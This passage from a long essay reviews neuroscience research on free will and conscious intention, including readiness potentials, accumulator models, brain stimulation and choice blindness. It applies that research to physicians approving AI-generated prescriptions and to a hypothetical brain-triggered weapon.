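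Those participants knew in advance that they would hold back, so the result doesn't show that anyone can veto a spontaneous urge. A more basic objection is that if unconscious activity produces the urge, it may produce the veto too. Libet replied that a veto might be a form of control that needs no unconscious preparation, but he had no independent evidence for treating the veto differently from the urge.

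Later work supports the part of his view that doesn't depend on consciousness. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer that detected readiness potentials as they developed and then showed people a stop signal. People could usually cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before it. The start of a readiness potential therefore doesn't commit a person to moving.

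### Predictions from scanners and single neurons

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues reported a much longer delay. People in a brain scanner watched letters that changed every half second, pressed a button with either the left or the right hand, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they chose. They typically dated the choice to about a second before the movement. But a computer program that looked for patterns in the scans could use activity from about seven seconds before the choice to predict which hand they would press with. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the activity of neurons, so the relevant activity may have begun up to ten seconds before the choice.

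The program was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2013 the same group reported a similar result for choices between adding and subtracting numbers, which they could predict four seconds ahead.

In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues made more precise recordings from twelve people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains because surgeons were looking for the source of their seizures. While these patients did Libet's task, many neurons in the frontal cortex changed their firing rate hundreds or even thousands of milliseconds before W time. A program could use neurons in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in starting movements, to tell a stretch of recording shortly before W time from an earlier stretch. According to Triggiani and colleagues, it was more than 80% accurate as early as 500 milliseconds before W time, while guessing would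 again have been 50% accurate.

These percentages don't mean the same thing. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, Aaron Schurger, Adina Roskies and Uri Maoz point out that a program with 60% accuracy may be detecting a slight leaning towards one hand rather than a decision. Someone with that leaning can still choose the other hand. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a program could predict choices like those in Soon's experiment about as well from people's previous choices alone. Low accuracy therefore isn't good evidence that the brain had already made a decision. It doesn't prove that the choice was still open either, since a scanner might give only a blurred picture of a decision already made.

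Fried's result is harder to explain as a leaning, because the neurons are close to the source of the movement and the accuracy is much higher. But all the trials he analysed ended in a movement, so they provide little information about how often the same neurons start to change their firing and then return to normal without the person moving.

### From early activity to an unconscious decision

The case for unconscious decisions needs more than the timeline. It can be set out as follows:

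1. The early brain activity is the decision to move, or shows that the brain has already made it.
2. This activity begins before W time.
3. W time is when the person becomes aware of the decision.
4. So the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding.
5. So the conscious intention does not cause the movement.

Some scientists have accepted most of this. The review *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* (2012) has a section headed "Voluntary action is unconsciously generated", which rests on the experiments by Libet and Soon. Another review, *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016), infers from an experiment by Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer that people become aware of choosing which finger to move after the brain has made the decision. In that experiment, people chose which index finger to move. When they reported an earlier W time, the readiness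 potential did not begin earlier, but the lateralised readiness potential did. This later signal is stronger on the side of the brain opposite the moving hand. However, when Alexander Schlegel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, they found no relationship between the lateralised readiness potential and W time.

The order of events in the second step is well established. The first and third steps are interpretations of what the electrodes and the clock measure, and most later research is about those two steps.

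The last step would not follow even if the others were true. Suppose a physician's brain settles on rejecting a prescription a third of a second before she is aware of having decided. It may have done so because she consciously read the allergy warning ten seconds earlier. To show that her conscious thinking had no effect, researchers would need evidence about the reading as well as the last half second.

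### Wanting to move and deciding to move

The philosopher Alfred Mele, one of Triggiani's co-authors, objects that Libet treated wanting, having an urge, intending and deciding as if they were the same. Libet's participants could describe the experience as any of these, though most settled on "wanting" or "urge". A person can want two incompatible things. In Mele's example, a man wants to go to two parties held at the same time, one in San Diego and one in San Francisco. While he only wants to go to both, he hasn't settled what he will do. When he decides on San Diego, he forms an intention and starts to make travel plans.

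Mele thinks the early part of the readiness potential may reflect a process that could lead to a decision, such as a developing urge or a general preparation to move. The decision might come later, perhaps around W time. Someone who feels an urge to scratch, for example, hasn't yet decided to scratch.

He supports this with reaction times. In an experiment that Haggard and Elena Magno published in 1999, people watched a Libet clock and pressed a button when they heard a signal, taking about 230 milliseconds on average. They presumably formed the intention to press right after hearing the signal, so an intention can produce a movement in less than a quarter of a second. If Libet's participants had formed their intentions at the start of the readiness potential, 550 milliseconds before the movement, those intentions would have taken more than twice as long to produce it. A defender of Libet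 could say that intentions develop more slowly without a signal to prompt them, but the comparison makes it doubtful that the decision occurs that early.

Libet's participants had also made a relevant decision much earlier. They had agreed to take part, understood the instructions, and intended to flick their wrists sometime in the next few seconds. Nobody has suggested that they did this unconsciously. Their brains had only to settle the exact moment, which didn't matter to anyone.

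Mele's argument shows that the recordings are compatible with a decision that comes after the first brain activity, but it doesn't show that this decision is conscious or that awareness of it helps cause the movement.

### Reading an intention off a clock

The third step depends on people being able to notice when an intention begins and match that moment to the position of a fast-moving spot. Wilhelm Wundt used a similar clock in the nineteenth century to study how people judge the timing of sounds and other events, and he knew that their reports were often wrong. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) reviews the many reasons for these errors. For example, people tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was, and the speed of the pointer affects the size and direction of the error.

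When people report the time of a sound, researchers can measure the error because they know when the sound occurred, but they have no such check for an intention. Han and colleagues add that the clock forces people to report a single moment for something that may develop gradually, or at the same time as other mental processes.

Events after the movement can also change W time. Hakwan Lau and colleagues delivered a magnetic pulse to the front of the supplementary motor area 200 milliseconds after people had moved. People then dated their intention about 16 milliseconds earlier than they did without the pulse. William Banks and Eve Isham gave people a button that they couldn't feel click, and played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after each press so that the press seemed to come later than it did. When the beep came later, people also gave a later time for their intention to press. These results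 suggest that people infer the time of their intention partly from when they think they moved.

Most of these effects amount to tens of milliseconds, much less than the gap between the start of the readiness potential and W time, so errors of this size would not reverse the order that Libet found. The more serious doubt is whether W time records when awareness begins or is a reconstruction people make when asked for a time. Triggiani and colleagues conclude that the time of conscious intention is still unknown.

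### How random drift can look like preparation

In 2012 Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the readiness potential, which challenges the first step. They suggested that when people have no reason to move at one moment and not another, random fluctuations in brain activity settle the timing. The person moves when the activity happens to drift up to a threshold. In their model, called a stochastic accumulator, the activity *u* changes in each short time step *dt* by

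*du* = (*I* − *ku*) *dt* + *cξ*√*dt*

Here *I* is a weak, constant push that comes from the instruction to move at some point soon. The leak *k* pulls the activity back down, more strongly the higher the activity is. The noise *ξ* is a random number, drawn anew at each step, that is as likely to be negative as positive, and *c* sets the size of the noise.

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, ran this model with *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1, time steps of 0.001 seconds and a threshold of 0.298. If the activity is at 0.20, the push and the leak together add (0.11 − 0.5 × 0.20) × 0.001 = 0.00001. The noise adds 0.1 × √0.001, or about 0.0032, multiplied by the random number. A random number of +1 would raise the activity to about 0.2032, and −1 would lower it to about 0.1968.

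Without the noise, the activity would approach *I*/*k* = 0.22 and never reach the threshold of 0.298, so the person would never move. The noise makes the activity fluctuate around 0.22 until a run of upward steps brings it to the threshold. This noise does not have to be truly random, so the model is compatible with determinism.

The slow build-up then results from how researchers calculate the average. Coin tosses show why. Start with a score of 0, add 1 for each head and subtract 1 for each tail, and "move" when the score first reaches 2. Six tosses can come out in 64 ways, and in five of them the score first reaches 2 on the sixth toss:

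| | Start | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Toss 5 | Toss 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Run B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Run C | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Run D | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Run E | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The average stays near zero and then climbs steeply because the table includes only runs that ended at the threshold. Every toss was fair, and the average of all 64 sequences would be zero throughout if nobody stopped at 2. Someone who saw only the bottom row might wrongly think that something began pushing the score up around the third toss.

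Researchers who average backwards from a movement make the same kind of selection. They include the stretches of activity that ended in a movement and leave out similar rises that did not. Because the level of brain activity at one moment depends on its level just before, it also changes more smoothly than a coin-toss score, which makes the average rise longer and more gradual. On this account, nothing in particular happens when the readiness potential begins. The decision, if that is the right word, occurs when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement and close to W time.

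Schurger and colleagues tested the idea by interrupting people with clicks at random times and asking them to press a button as fast as possible after each one. If the activity is always drifting, it should sometimes be near the threshold by chance when a click comes, and people should then respond faster. As they expected, something like a readiness potential preceded the fastest responses, even though nobody could have predicted the click.

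Later versions of the model add a lower threshold for awareness. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) describe one in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*. When the activity crosses the lower threshold, the person experiences an intention but isn't yet committed to moving. If the activity then falls back, the person has vetoed the movement. This fits Libet's observation that people feel urges they don't act on, but explains a veto without a separate conscious power.

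Other models can produce a similar curve, including one in which activity rises steadily at a different speed each time, so the accumulator hasn't been shown to be the right explanation. But Libet's argument depends on the start of the readiness potential marking a decision, and the accumulator plausibly explains how the same recordings could arise without a decision at that point.

### Choices that matter

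If random drift produces the readiness potential, the potential should be weak or absent when people have a reason for choosing. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues tested this in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), using choices about charity. Participants first rated 50 nonprofit organisations, some of which campaigned on opposite sides of issues such as abortion and gun control. They then saw the causes of two organisations at a time and pressed a key with the left or right hand as soon as they had decided. In some blocks, they chose which organisation should get $1,000. In others, each organisation would get $500 whichever key they pressed. A lottery determined which of the donations the researchers made.

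The researchers analysed data from 18 people. When the choice mattered, participants took 2.3 seconds on average and picked the organisation they had rated higher 91% of the time. When it didn't, they took 1 second and picked the higher-rated one 52% of the time, which is close to chance. A readiness potential appeared before the choices that didn't matter, but the researchers found no clear sign of one before the choices that determined where the donation went.

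Failing to find a readiness potential doesn't show that there isn't one, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor here is how many times more probable the data are if there is a readiness potential than if there isn't. A value of 1 favours neither possibility. By the convention they used, values above 3 are substantial evidence for a readiness potential, and values below about a third are substantial evidence against one.

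| What the researchers measured | Choices without consequences | Choices that directed the donation |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage in the last half second, original baseline | 1,016 (easy), 307 (hard) | 0.97 (easy), 0.47 (hard) |
| The same, with a baseline closer to the movement | about 50,000 | 0.332 |
| Slope of the voltage over the last second | above 10²⁵ | 0.31 (easy), 0.09 (hard) |

A choice counted as easy if the participant had given the two organisations very different ratings. The first row is strong evidence for a readiness potential before inconsequential choices but is inconclusive about the others. A value of 0.97 is almost no evidence either way. The researchers then measured the voltage against a different baseline, close to the movement, which brought the value to 0.332, almost exactly on their cut-off. But that baseline also removes any slow build-up that came before it. The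 slope doesn't depend on the baseline and gives better evidence that there was no build-up, although 5 of the 18 participants had a significant slope in the expected direction when the researchers analysed them individually.

Maoz and colleagues accept that the readiness potential may have been greatly reduced rather than absent. Either result would count against treating it as a general sign that the brain has made a decision, since people pressed the same keys in both conditions. But the researchers didn't ask when participants became aware of deciding, so the experiment doesn't show that people make important choices consciously. Some other brain activity must still have come before those choices.

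*A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025) found a result in the opposite direction. Its 50 participants chose between two options on a screen by squeezing a grip in one hand or the other. In some blocks, the better choice earned them more money, and in others neither choice earned anything. The readiness potential was stronger before the rewarded choices.

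The evidence for this was modest. The four Bayes factors comparing the size and slope of the signal between rewarded and unrewarded choices ranged from about 2 to 4. Making the rewarded choices harder had no clear effect. The task also differed from Maoz's in ways that could matter. People chose for their own benefit and had to wait at least a second before responding, so they may have finished deciding and then chosen a moment to squeeze. They also squeezed harder for rewarded choices, and Pech and colleagues cite earlier work in which greater effort produced a larger readiness potential. The stronger signal could therefore reflect the effort of squeezing more than the decision.

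Three other experiments found no significant difference between the signals before meaningful and meaningless choices. In one, people decided whether to make a 192-metre bungee jump or a one-metre jump. Pech and colleagues note that these studies' statistical methods couldn't show that the signals were the same. *Voluntary action as problem-solving* (2025) used brain scans that also suggest some overlap. When 26 people worked out their own solutions to a puzzle, some of the same frontal areas were active as in simple voluntary movements. The accumulator may well explain flicking a wrist for no reason, but nobody has established a simple rule for what the readiness potential does when people have reasons for their choices.

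### Interrupting people before they act

Researchers can interrupt people and ask whether they are about to move, instead of asking them afterward to remember when they wanted to. Gavenas and colleagues had people press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. If a tone sounded first, they had to hold back and say whether they had been preparing to press. In the 20 people analysed, brain activity just before the tone was about the same whether they said yes or no. The Bayes factor was 0.091, so the data were about 11 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one.

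A readiness potential did precede the tone when people failed to hold back and pressed the key anyway. When the researchers counted these failures as cases of reported preparation, a difference appeared. They think some earlier studies linked the readiness potential to awareness because those studies couldn't separate people who were preparing from people who could no longer stop.

If the early readiness potential were an unconscious decision that people could detect when asked, it should have been stronger before people answered yes. The best-fitting model the researchers tried combined random drift with reports based on how the activity changed just after the tone. In that model, asking the question helps to produce the answer. But the researchers also found that the results would look the same if people's reports depended on some other brain activity.

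Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) used a more purposeful task in *Action fluency and conscious intention*. People had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Between words, a tone sometimes interrupted them, and they said whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which word. People became more likely than not to report an intention 1.1 seconds before their estimated start of typing in one experiment and 1.3 seconds before it in the other. That is far earlier than results from a Libet clock would suggest.

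Unlike Gavenas and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that activity resembling a readiness potential was stronger before the tone when people reported an intention. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement, since someone who has just thought of "giraffe" has something definite to report, while someone waiting to press a key may have only a vague sense of being ready. The timing is also uncertain because the researchers had to estimate when an interrupted person would have typed. For the first experiment, the plausible range was 0.4 to 1.8 seconds.

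In an earlier study that used interruptions, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett found that intention was first detectable 1.4 seconds before movement, while the readiness potential began 2.2 seconds before. So brain activity may still come first even if awareness begins much earlier than Libet thought. We should expect this if thoughts depend on the brain. But the recordings haven't shown that the early activity is a decision.

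### What kind of choice is an approval?

None of these researchers recorded people overseeing an AI system, so applying their results to oversight is an inference. A physician who checks an AI's prescription against the patient's answers before approving or rejecting it seems much closer to the participants choosing a charity than to those flicking a wrist. She has reasons for and against approving it, and the patient will bear the consequences. If she reads for 20 seconds before clicking, her reading also comes well before a readiness potential that begins half a second before the click. If she takes in an allergy warning during that time, she meets Levy's consciousness requirement.

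Her fortieth approval of the day may be different. If she is in a hurry and the AI is nearly always right, she may click "approve" without taking in the details. The facts about the options then barely affect her choice, and in that respect it resembles the inconsequential choices in Maoz's experiment. Participants made those choices in about 1 second, whether the organisations' ratings were close or far apart. When the choice mattered, they took 2.1 seconds if the ratings were far apart and 2.5 seconds if they were close.

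The resemblance is only partial. The participants had no reason to prefer one key, while the physician still has a good reason to reject a harmful cream, even if she doesn't notice that reason. Random drift also probably doesn't explain what she does. Each new case on the screen prompts her to respond, and out of habit she nearly always responds the same way. Hurried approvals may therefore be more like habits than like either kind of choice that Maoz studied, and we can learn little about them from the readiness potential.

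A version of Soon's result would be worrying here. If someone could predict the physician's decision before she saw the case, nothing in the case could be making much difference. But predicting her decisions wouldn't require a scanner if she approves 95% of prescriptions, because a program that always guesses "approve" will be right 95% of the time. A hospital could learn more by checking its own records to see whether she slows down for difficult cases and whether an allergy warning changes her answer.

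## What brain stimulation shows about will and self-knowledge

Recordings can show that brain activity comes before a movement, but they can't easily show which activity moves the hand and which makes the person feel she intends to move it. Surgeons can test this more directly by passing a current through a small area of a patient's brain and asking the patient what happened. They do this to find areas they must not damage when they remove a tumour or the source of epilepsy. The patient can be awake because the brain doesn't feel pain.

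### Movements without will, and will without movement

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who operated on hundreds of patients in Montreal, described their reactions to electrical stimulation of the brain in *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975). When he stimulated the motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles, a patient's hand would move, and when asked about it the patient would say, "I didn't do that. You did." Patients who cried out under the current told him he had pulled the sound out of them. Penfield also wrote that he had found no place in the cortex where a current made a patient decide anything, and he took this as a reason to think the mind is separate from the brain.

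It is a weak reason, because deciding probably takes coordinated activity in several areas, and a current from one electrode is more likely to disrupt that activity than to imitate it. But Penfield's patients do show that people don't treat every movement of their bodies as something they did.

The physiologist José Delgado described a patient who turned his head and looked around whenever Delgado stimulated a site deep in his brain. The patient thought he was doing this himself and always gave a reason, such as that he was looking for his slippers or had heard a noise. This was one patient, and the current may have given him a real wish to look around. If it didn't, he was inventing reasons for a movement Delgado had caused.

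Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, came closer to producing an intention. They worked with 13 people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the inner surfaces of their brains for several days. While the patients named pictures on cards, the researchers stimulated 299 sites for up to five seconds at a time, raising the current in small steps to at most 10 milliamperes. Stimulating 81 of the sites moved part of the body. Four patients reported an urge to move, or a feeling that they were about to, at a total of 15 sites.

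At one of these sites, a patient felt a "need to do something with right hand" at 4 milliamperes. At 5 milliamperes, her hand turned and her arm straightened as if to push something away. At a neighbouring site, 4 milliamperes gave her an urge to move her right leg inward, but 5 milliamperes rotated her right shoulder. Some sites that produced an urge never produced a movement, however strong the current. The urge therefore isn't simply a weak version of the movement, although the two often involve the same part of the body.

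In a study published in 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. A current in the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. On the left side, it made them want to move their lips or talk. At 5 milliamperes, one patient felt a desire to lick his lips. At 8 milliamperes he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" He had done neither, and recordings from patients' muscles showed no activity.

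The same team found the opposite effect in the premotor cortex, just in front of the motor cortex. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) describes a patient whose left wrist, fingers and elbow bent while his forearm rotated. When the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything, he said no. Yong also reports that the parietal patients used words such as "will" and "desire" without prompting, whereas Fried's patients felt urges that seemed to go beyond their own will.

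Premotor stimulation can also stop a voluntary action without the person noticing. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* (2020), patients performed a hand task and reported how it was going. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or the area that receives touch signals stopped the hand, but only premotor stimulation left patients unaware that they had stopped.

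These studies show that stimulation can produce a movement without the feeling of willing it, or the feeling without the movement. They don't show that surgeons can produce a decision, because, as Triggiani and colleagues point out, a person can have an urge and intend not to act on it. It is also unclear whether a patient could tell an induced intention from one of her own. *Free will debates* calls this the crucial point and says Desmurget's team didn't test it.

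The parietal result also comes from very few people, all with brain tumours. In *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, magnetic pulses over the motor and premotor areas made people feel movements that hadn't occurred, but pulses over the parietal cortex had no such effect. This doesn't directly contradict Desmurget's result, because the stimulation lasted half a second instead of four seconds and mostly reached different sites, and the study tested for a sensation of movement, not an intention to move. But one of Desmurget's patients had a tumour near the stimulated site, which could have changed how that part of the brain worked.

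### Influencing a choice from outside

In 1992 Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues reported that they could influence which hand people chose to move. Participants waited for the click of a magnetic coil, then chose which index finger to extend. When the coil sent a pulse into the motor cortex on one side, participants who responded within about 200 milliseconds more often used the hand on the opposite side. The pulse had no effect on slower responses. Participants didn't notice any influence and felt that they were choosing freely.

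Writers on free will often cite this experiment, but later evidence gives it little support. In 2003 Mark Hallett, one of the original researchers, tried again with two other colleagues and found no reliable effect on the choice of hand. *Dual-hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex* (2019) also found no effect on movement selection, though it used a weak steady current and so didn't repeat the original experiment.

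Even if the original result were sound, it would apply only to very fast choices in which participants had no reason to prefer one option over another. Nobody has used a magnetic pulse to make a physician approve a cream after she has read an allergy warning. The claim that people didn't notice the influence is plausible, since they had nothing to compare their choices with, but it assumes that the pulse did influence them.

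### Separating intention, action and effect

Brain-machine interfaces allow a finer test. These devices decode activity in a paralysed person's brain and use it to control a machine or the person's own muscles. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) worked with a man who had electrodes in his motor cortex. When a computer detected that he was trying to close his hand, it stimulated his forearm muscles, making his hand squeeze a ball. A tone followed 300 milliseconds later.

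The researchers could remove any link in this chain by closing his hand when he hadn't intended it, detecting his intention without moving his hand, or leaving out the tone. He watched a clock like Libet's and reported the time of his intention, the movement or the tone. The table gives the times he reported relative to when his hand moved, or would have moved.

| What happened | Reported time of intention | Reported time of movement |
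|---|---|---|
| Intention, movement and tone | 597 ms before | 526 ms before |
| Movement and tone without intention | not applicable | 355 ms before |
| Intention and tone without movement | 796 ms before | not applicable |

He judged that his movements happened about half a second earlier than they did, possibly because of his injury or his long training with the interface, so the differences between the rows matter more than the absolute times. When he intended a movement and it happened, the intention and the movement seemed only 71 milliseconds apart. The movement seemed to come later when he hadn't intended it, and the intention seemed to come earlier when no movement followed. Leaving out the tone had no clear effect on the perceived time of either.

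The reported time of an intention therefore depends partly on what happens next, which suggests that people partly reconstruct when they intended to act. But neurons in the man's motor cortex also became active within roughly 120 milliseconds of the time he reported intending to move, even when his hand stayed still. His report seems to have been partly a reconstruction and partly based on activity in his brain. It is hard to conclude more from one participant.

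Other interface studies bear on whether awareness comes too late. The talk abstract *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex* reports that researchers could detect a commitment to act about 250 milliseconds before movement, by which time participants said they were already aware of their decision. Serino and Blanke (2022) report that a paralysed user's motor cortex also processed mismatches between the decoded command and the feedback he received.

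But a brain-computer interface can also act too soon. *Implicit mechanisms of intention* (Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a paralysed participant who played a virtual piano through electrodes in the parietal cortex. The participant said that the keys sometimes "just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it". In experiments with two people, activity in this area rose hundreds of milliseconds before they reported an urge to move.

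Aflalo and colleagues then let one participant choose on each trial whether to take part, before she knew which movement she would have to make. She took part in about 65% of 286 trials. When the instruction appeared, activity related to the movement developed if she had chosen to take part. If she had declined, it was absent or quickly faded. So the activity that came before her urge was part of carrying out a choice she had already made, not an unconscious decision to move.

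After the instruction, her brain activity moved away from its resting pattern and settled about halfway to the boundary at which a decoder would classify it as movement. It then drifted towards the movement pattern before she felt the urge to move, which explains how a decoder could trigger a movement early. Aflalo and colleagues found that a suitably designed decoder could time the device's movements to match her awareness of the urge. The decoder's designer therefore has some control over whether the device acts on her preparation to move or on her intention.

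### Wegner's argument

The psychologist Daniel Wegner used evidence of this kind in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). He argued that people don't directly perceive their thoughts causing their actions. They infer it when a thought comes just before an action, fits the action, and no other cause is obvious. In his view, unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action, and the feeling of willing comes from inferring that one caused the other.

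In his best-known experiment, run with Thalia Wheatley, two people shared a computer mouse and moved a pointer over a screen of small pictures. One of them secretly worked for the researchers. The real participant heard words through headphones, such as "swan", and on some trials the accomplice forced the pointer to stop on the swan. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop when they heard the word one to five seconds before it than when they heard the word 30 seconds before or just after.

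Wegner also discussed facilitated communication, in which a helper steadies the hand of a person with a severe disability at a keyboard. Many helpers believed that the other person was typing. But when researchers showed the two people different pictures, the typed answers described what the helper had seen, so the helpers were producing the words without feeling that they were.

These cases show that people can be wrong about whether they caused something, at least when two people share control, but not that the feeling of willing is always an inference. Haggard (2019), in *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition*, argues that if people simply interpreted their movements afterwards, those with Tourette syndrome should feel their tics are voluntary, since tics use much of the same brain circuitry as voluntary movements, but they usually don't. On that view, people also shouldn't feel an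 urge to make a movement that never happens, but Fried's patients did. Haggard accepts that reconstruction plays a large role but thinks people also perceive some of their own preparation to move.

Wegner could reply that Fried's patients had an urge, not the full feeling of having willed an action, and that a person with a tic lacks the right thought beforehand. That would save the claim that the full feeling involves an inference, but it would also concede that people have some awareness of their motor preparation to base the inference on. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* similarly argues that if a weak current produces an urge and a stronger one at the same site moves the same part of the body, the urge is probably connected with real preparation and isn't just a delayed display of a decision made elsewhere.

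Even if the feeling were entirely an inference, conscious intentions could still have effects. A current in the visual cortex can make a blind person see a flash of light, but seeing a red light still causes drivers to stop. Stimulation shows that the brain can produce an experience without its usual cause, but it doesn't show what that experience does in normal circumstances.

The comparison is limited because people can check what they see by touching it or asking someone else, but they have no independent way to check a feeling of willing. The stimulation studies therefore don't show that the feeling is accurate either.

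Wegner compared conscious will to a ship's compass, which gives the heading but doesn't steer. But a sailor may turn the wheel because of what the compass shows. Similarly, a physician who notices that she is about to approve a case without reading it can stop. The feeling of willing an action also differs from the intention to do it. She could be wrong about what made her finger move at 3:02, even if her plan that morning to read every allergy section affected what she did all afternoon.

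There is direct evidence that such plans affect behavior. Sarah Milne and colleagues asked students to exercise during the following week. Some only read material about heart disease, while others read it and wrote down when and where they would exercise. About 91% of those who made a plan exercised, compared with 35% of those who only read. Alfred Mele cites results like this against Wegner. A defender of Wegner can say that the brain activity underlying the plan caused the exercise and the awareness was incidental. But the students formed their plans by consciously thinking about a place and a time, and nobody has shown that they could have done as well without that conscious thought.

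### Reasons that people invent

There is better evidence for the more modest conclusion that people often don't know why they did something. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the fabric, and none mentioned the pair's position.

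In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated what they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used a magician's trick to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting suspicions they mentioned afterwards. Many explained their choice by citing features, such as earrings, that the face they had actually chosen lacked.

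Faces are easy to confuse, and nothing depended on the answer, but in 2012 Hall and colleagues found the same effect with moral opinions. They surveyed 160 people on moral questions and secretly reversed the wording of two statements after people had answered. When asked to explain their positions, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

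Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu (2010), in *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness*, describe a different kind of ignorance. Thirteen people used a joystick to follow a moving circle on a screen. Between sessions, the researchers changed how far the joystick had to move to cover the same distance on the screen, from 6 to 24 centimetres, and no participant noticed. Carota and colleagues conclude that people are mainly aware of what they are trying to do, not of the details of how they move. This ignorance doesn't undermine responsibility, because a physician can be responsible for pressing the button without knowing how her finger reached it. Choice blindness is more serious because it concerns why she pressed it.

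### When an overseer explains an approval

Suppose a patient in the Utah pilot asks a physician why she approved his cream, and she says that his rash was mild and he had no allergies. She believes these were her reasons, but she may have approved the cream because the AI recommended it, and thought of the reasons only when he asked. She may not be able to tell from her own experience which is true.

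Whether this undermines answerability depends on what the patient wants from her. If he wants to know whether the decision was justified, her account can still be useful, because another physician can check whether the rash was mild. Giving these reasons also commits her to them. If he then points to an allergy on his form, she has to admit that the approval was a mistake or find a better defence, whatever originally led her to press the button. Answerability in Scanlon's sense mostly concerns this ability to judge reasons and respond to criticism, which choice blindness leaves intact.

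Her account is much weaker evidence of whether she will do better next time. A physician who wrongly believes that she weighed the allergies will promise to keep weighing them, and the promise will change nothing. This is also a problem for Pereboom's version of blame, which starts by asking the wrongdoer why she acted. A sincere but false answer could lead people to try to correct the wrong fault. If she never judged the rash, apologizing for misjudging it isn't quite right either.

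The experiments also suggest a risk specific to approval records. If a system recorded "approved" for a case that a physician had rejected, she might defend the approval when asked about it a week later, so her willingness to defend a decision is poor evidence that she made it. Researchers haven't tested this on physicians reviewing AI prescriptions, and a medical record would give her more information than a photograph of a face.

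People seem to understand their choices better when they are questioned carefully about them. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but interviewed some participants about how they had made their choice before showing them the swapped picture. These participants noticed 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% for those who weren't interviewed. A hospital couldn't interview a physician about every cream, but it could ask her to write down her main reason before she sees the AI's recommendation, and sometimes compare her stated reasons with what she does when the facts change. If she says allergies matter but approves the same creams with or without them, the hospital should rely on her record of approvals, rather than her explanation, to judge what affects her decisions.

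### A weapon that fires on a brain signal

In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) asks what happens to human control if a machine acts on a brain signal before the person can think about it. The article examines two imaginary ways a soldier with a brain implant could control a machine gun on an unmanned vehicle. In the active version, he looks through the vehicle's camera, identifies a target and imagines pressing a button. In the reactive version, he sees a rapid series of images, and the gun fires when the implant detects his brain's response to a target. That response occurs about 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees the image, before he is aware of it.

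Koecke argues that the soldier becomes part of the weapon system because it can't work without his brain, though he remains a combatant with a combatant's duties. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons and means of warfare, so they have to review the soldier and the machine together. They must check whether the system can comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, and proportionality forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

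The active interface passes, since the soldier can hesitate and look again, as with other remotely controlled weapons. An example that Koecke takes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey shows the difficulty with the reactive interface. A man without a uniform fires a rifle near a group of soldiers to shoot a wolf that took one of his goats. A soldier who has time to look might work this out. With the reactive interface, his brain may respond to the rifle, and the soldier's weapon will fire before he can work it out. In an earlier experiment with rapid images, people who had to pick out armed figures and spare unarmed ones had median error rates between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up.

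Koecke argues that testing would not be enough to solve this. The soldier could use the interface in a simulation and then review each case consciously. If the two judgments nearly always agreed, his commanders could predict that the weapon would choose lawful targets. But the law also requires constant care to spare civilians during operations, and letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious precaution. Koecke doesn't accept the need for speed as an excuse, since a ban would bind both sides, and an army can't justify the weapon because of a pace of fighting that the weapon itself creates.

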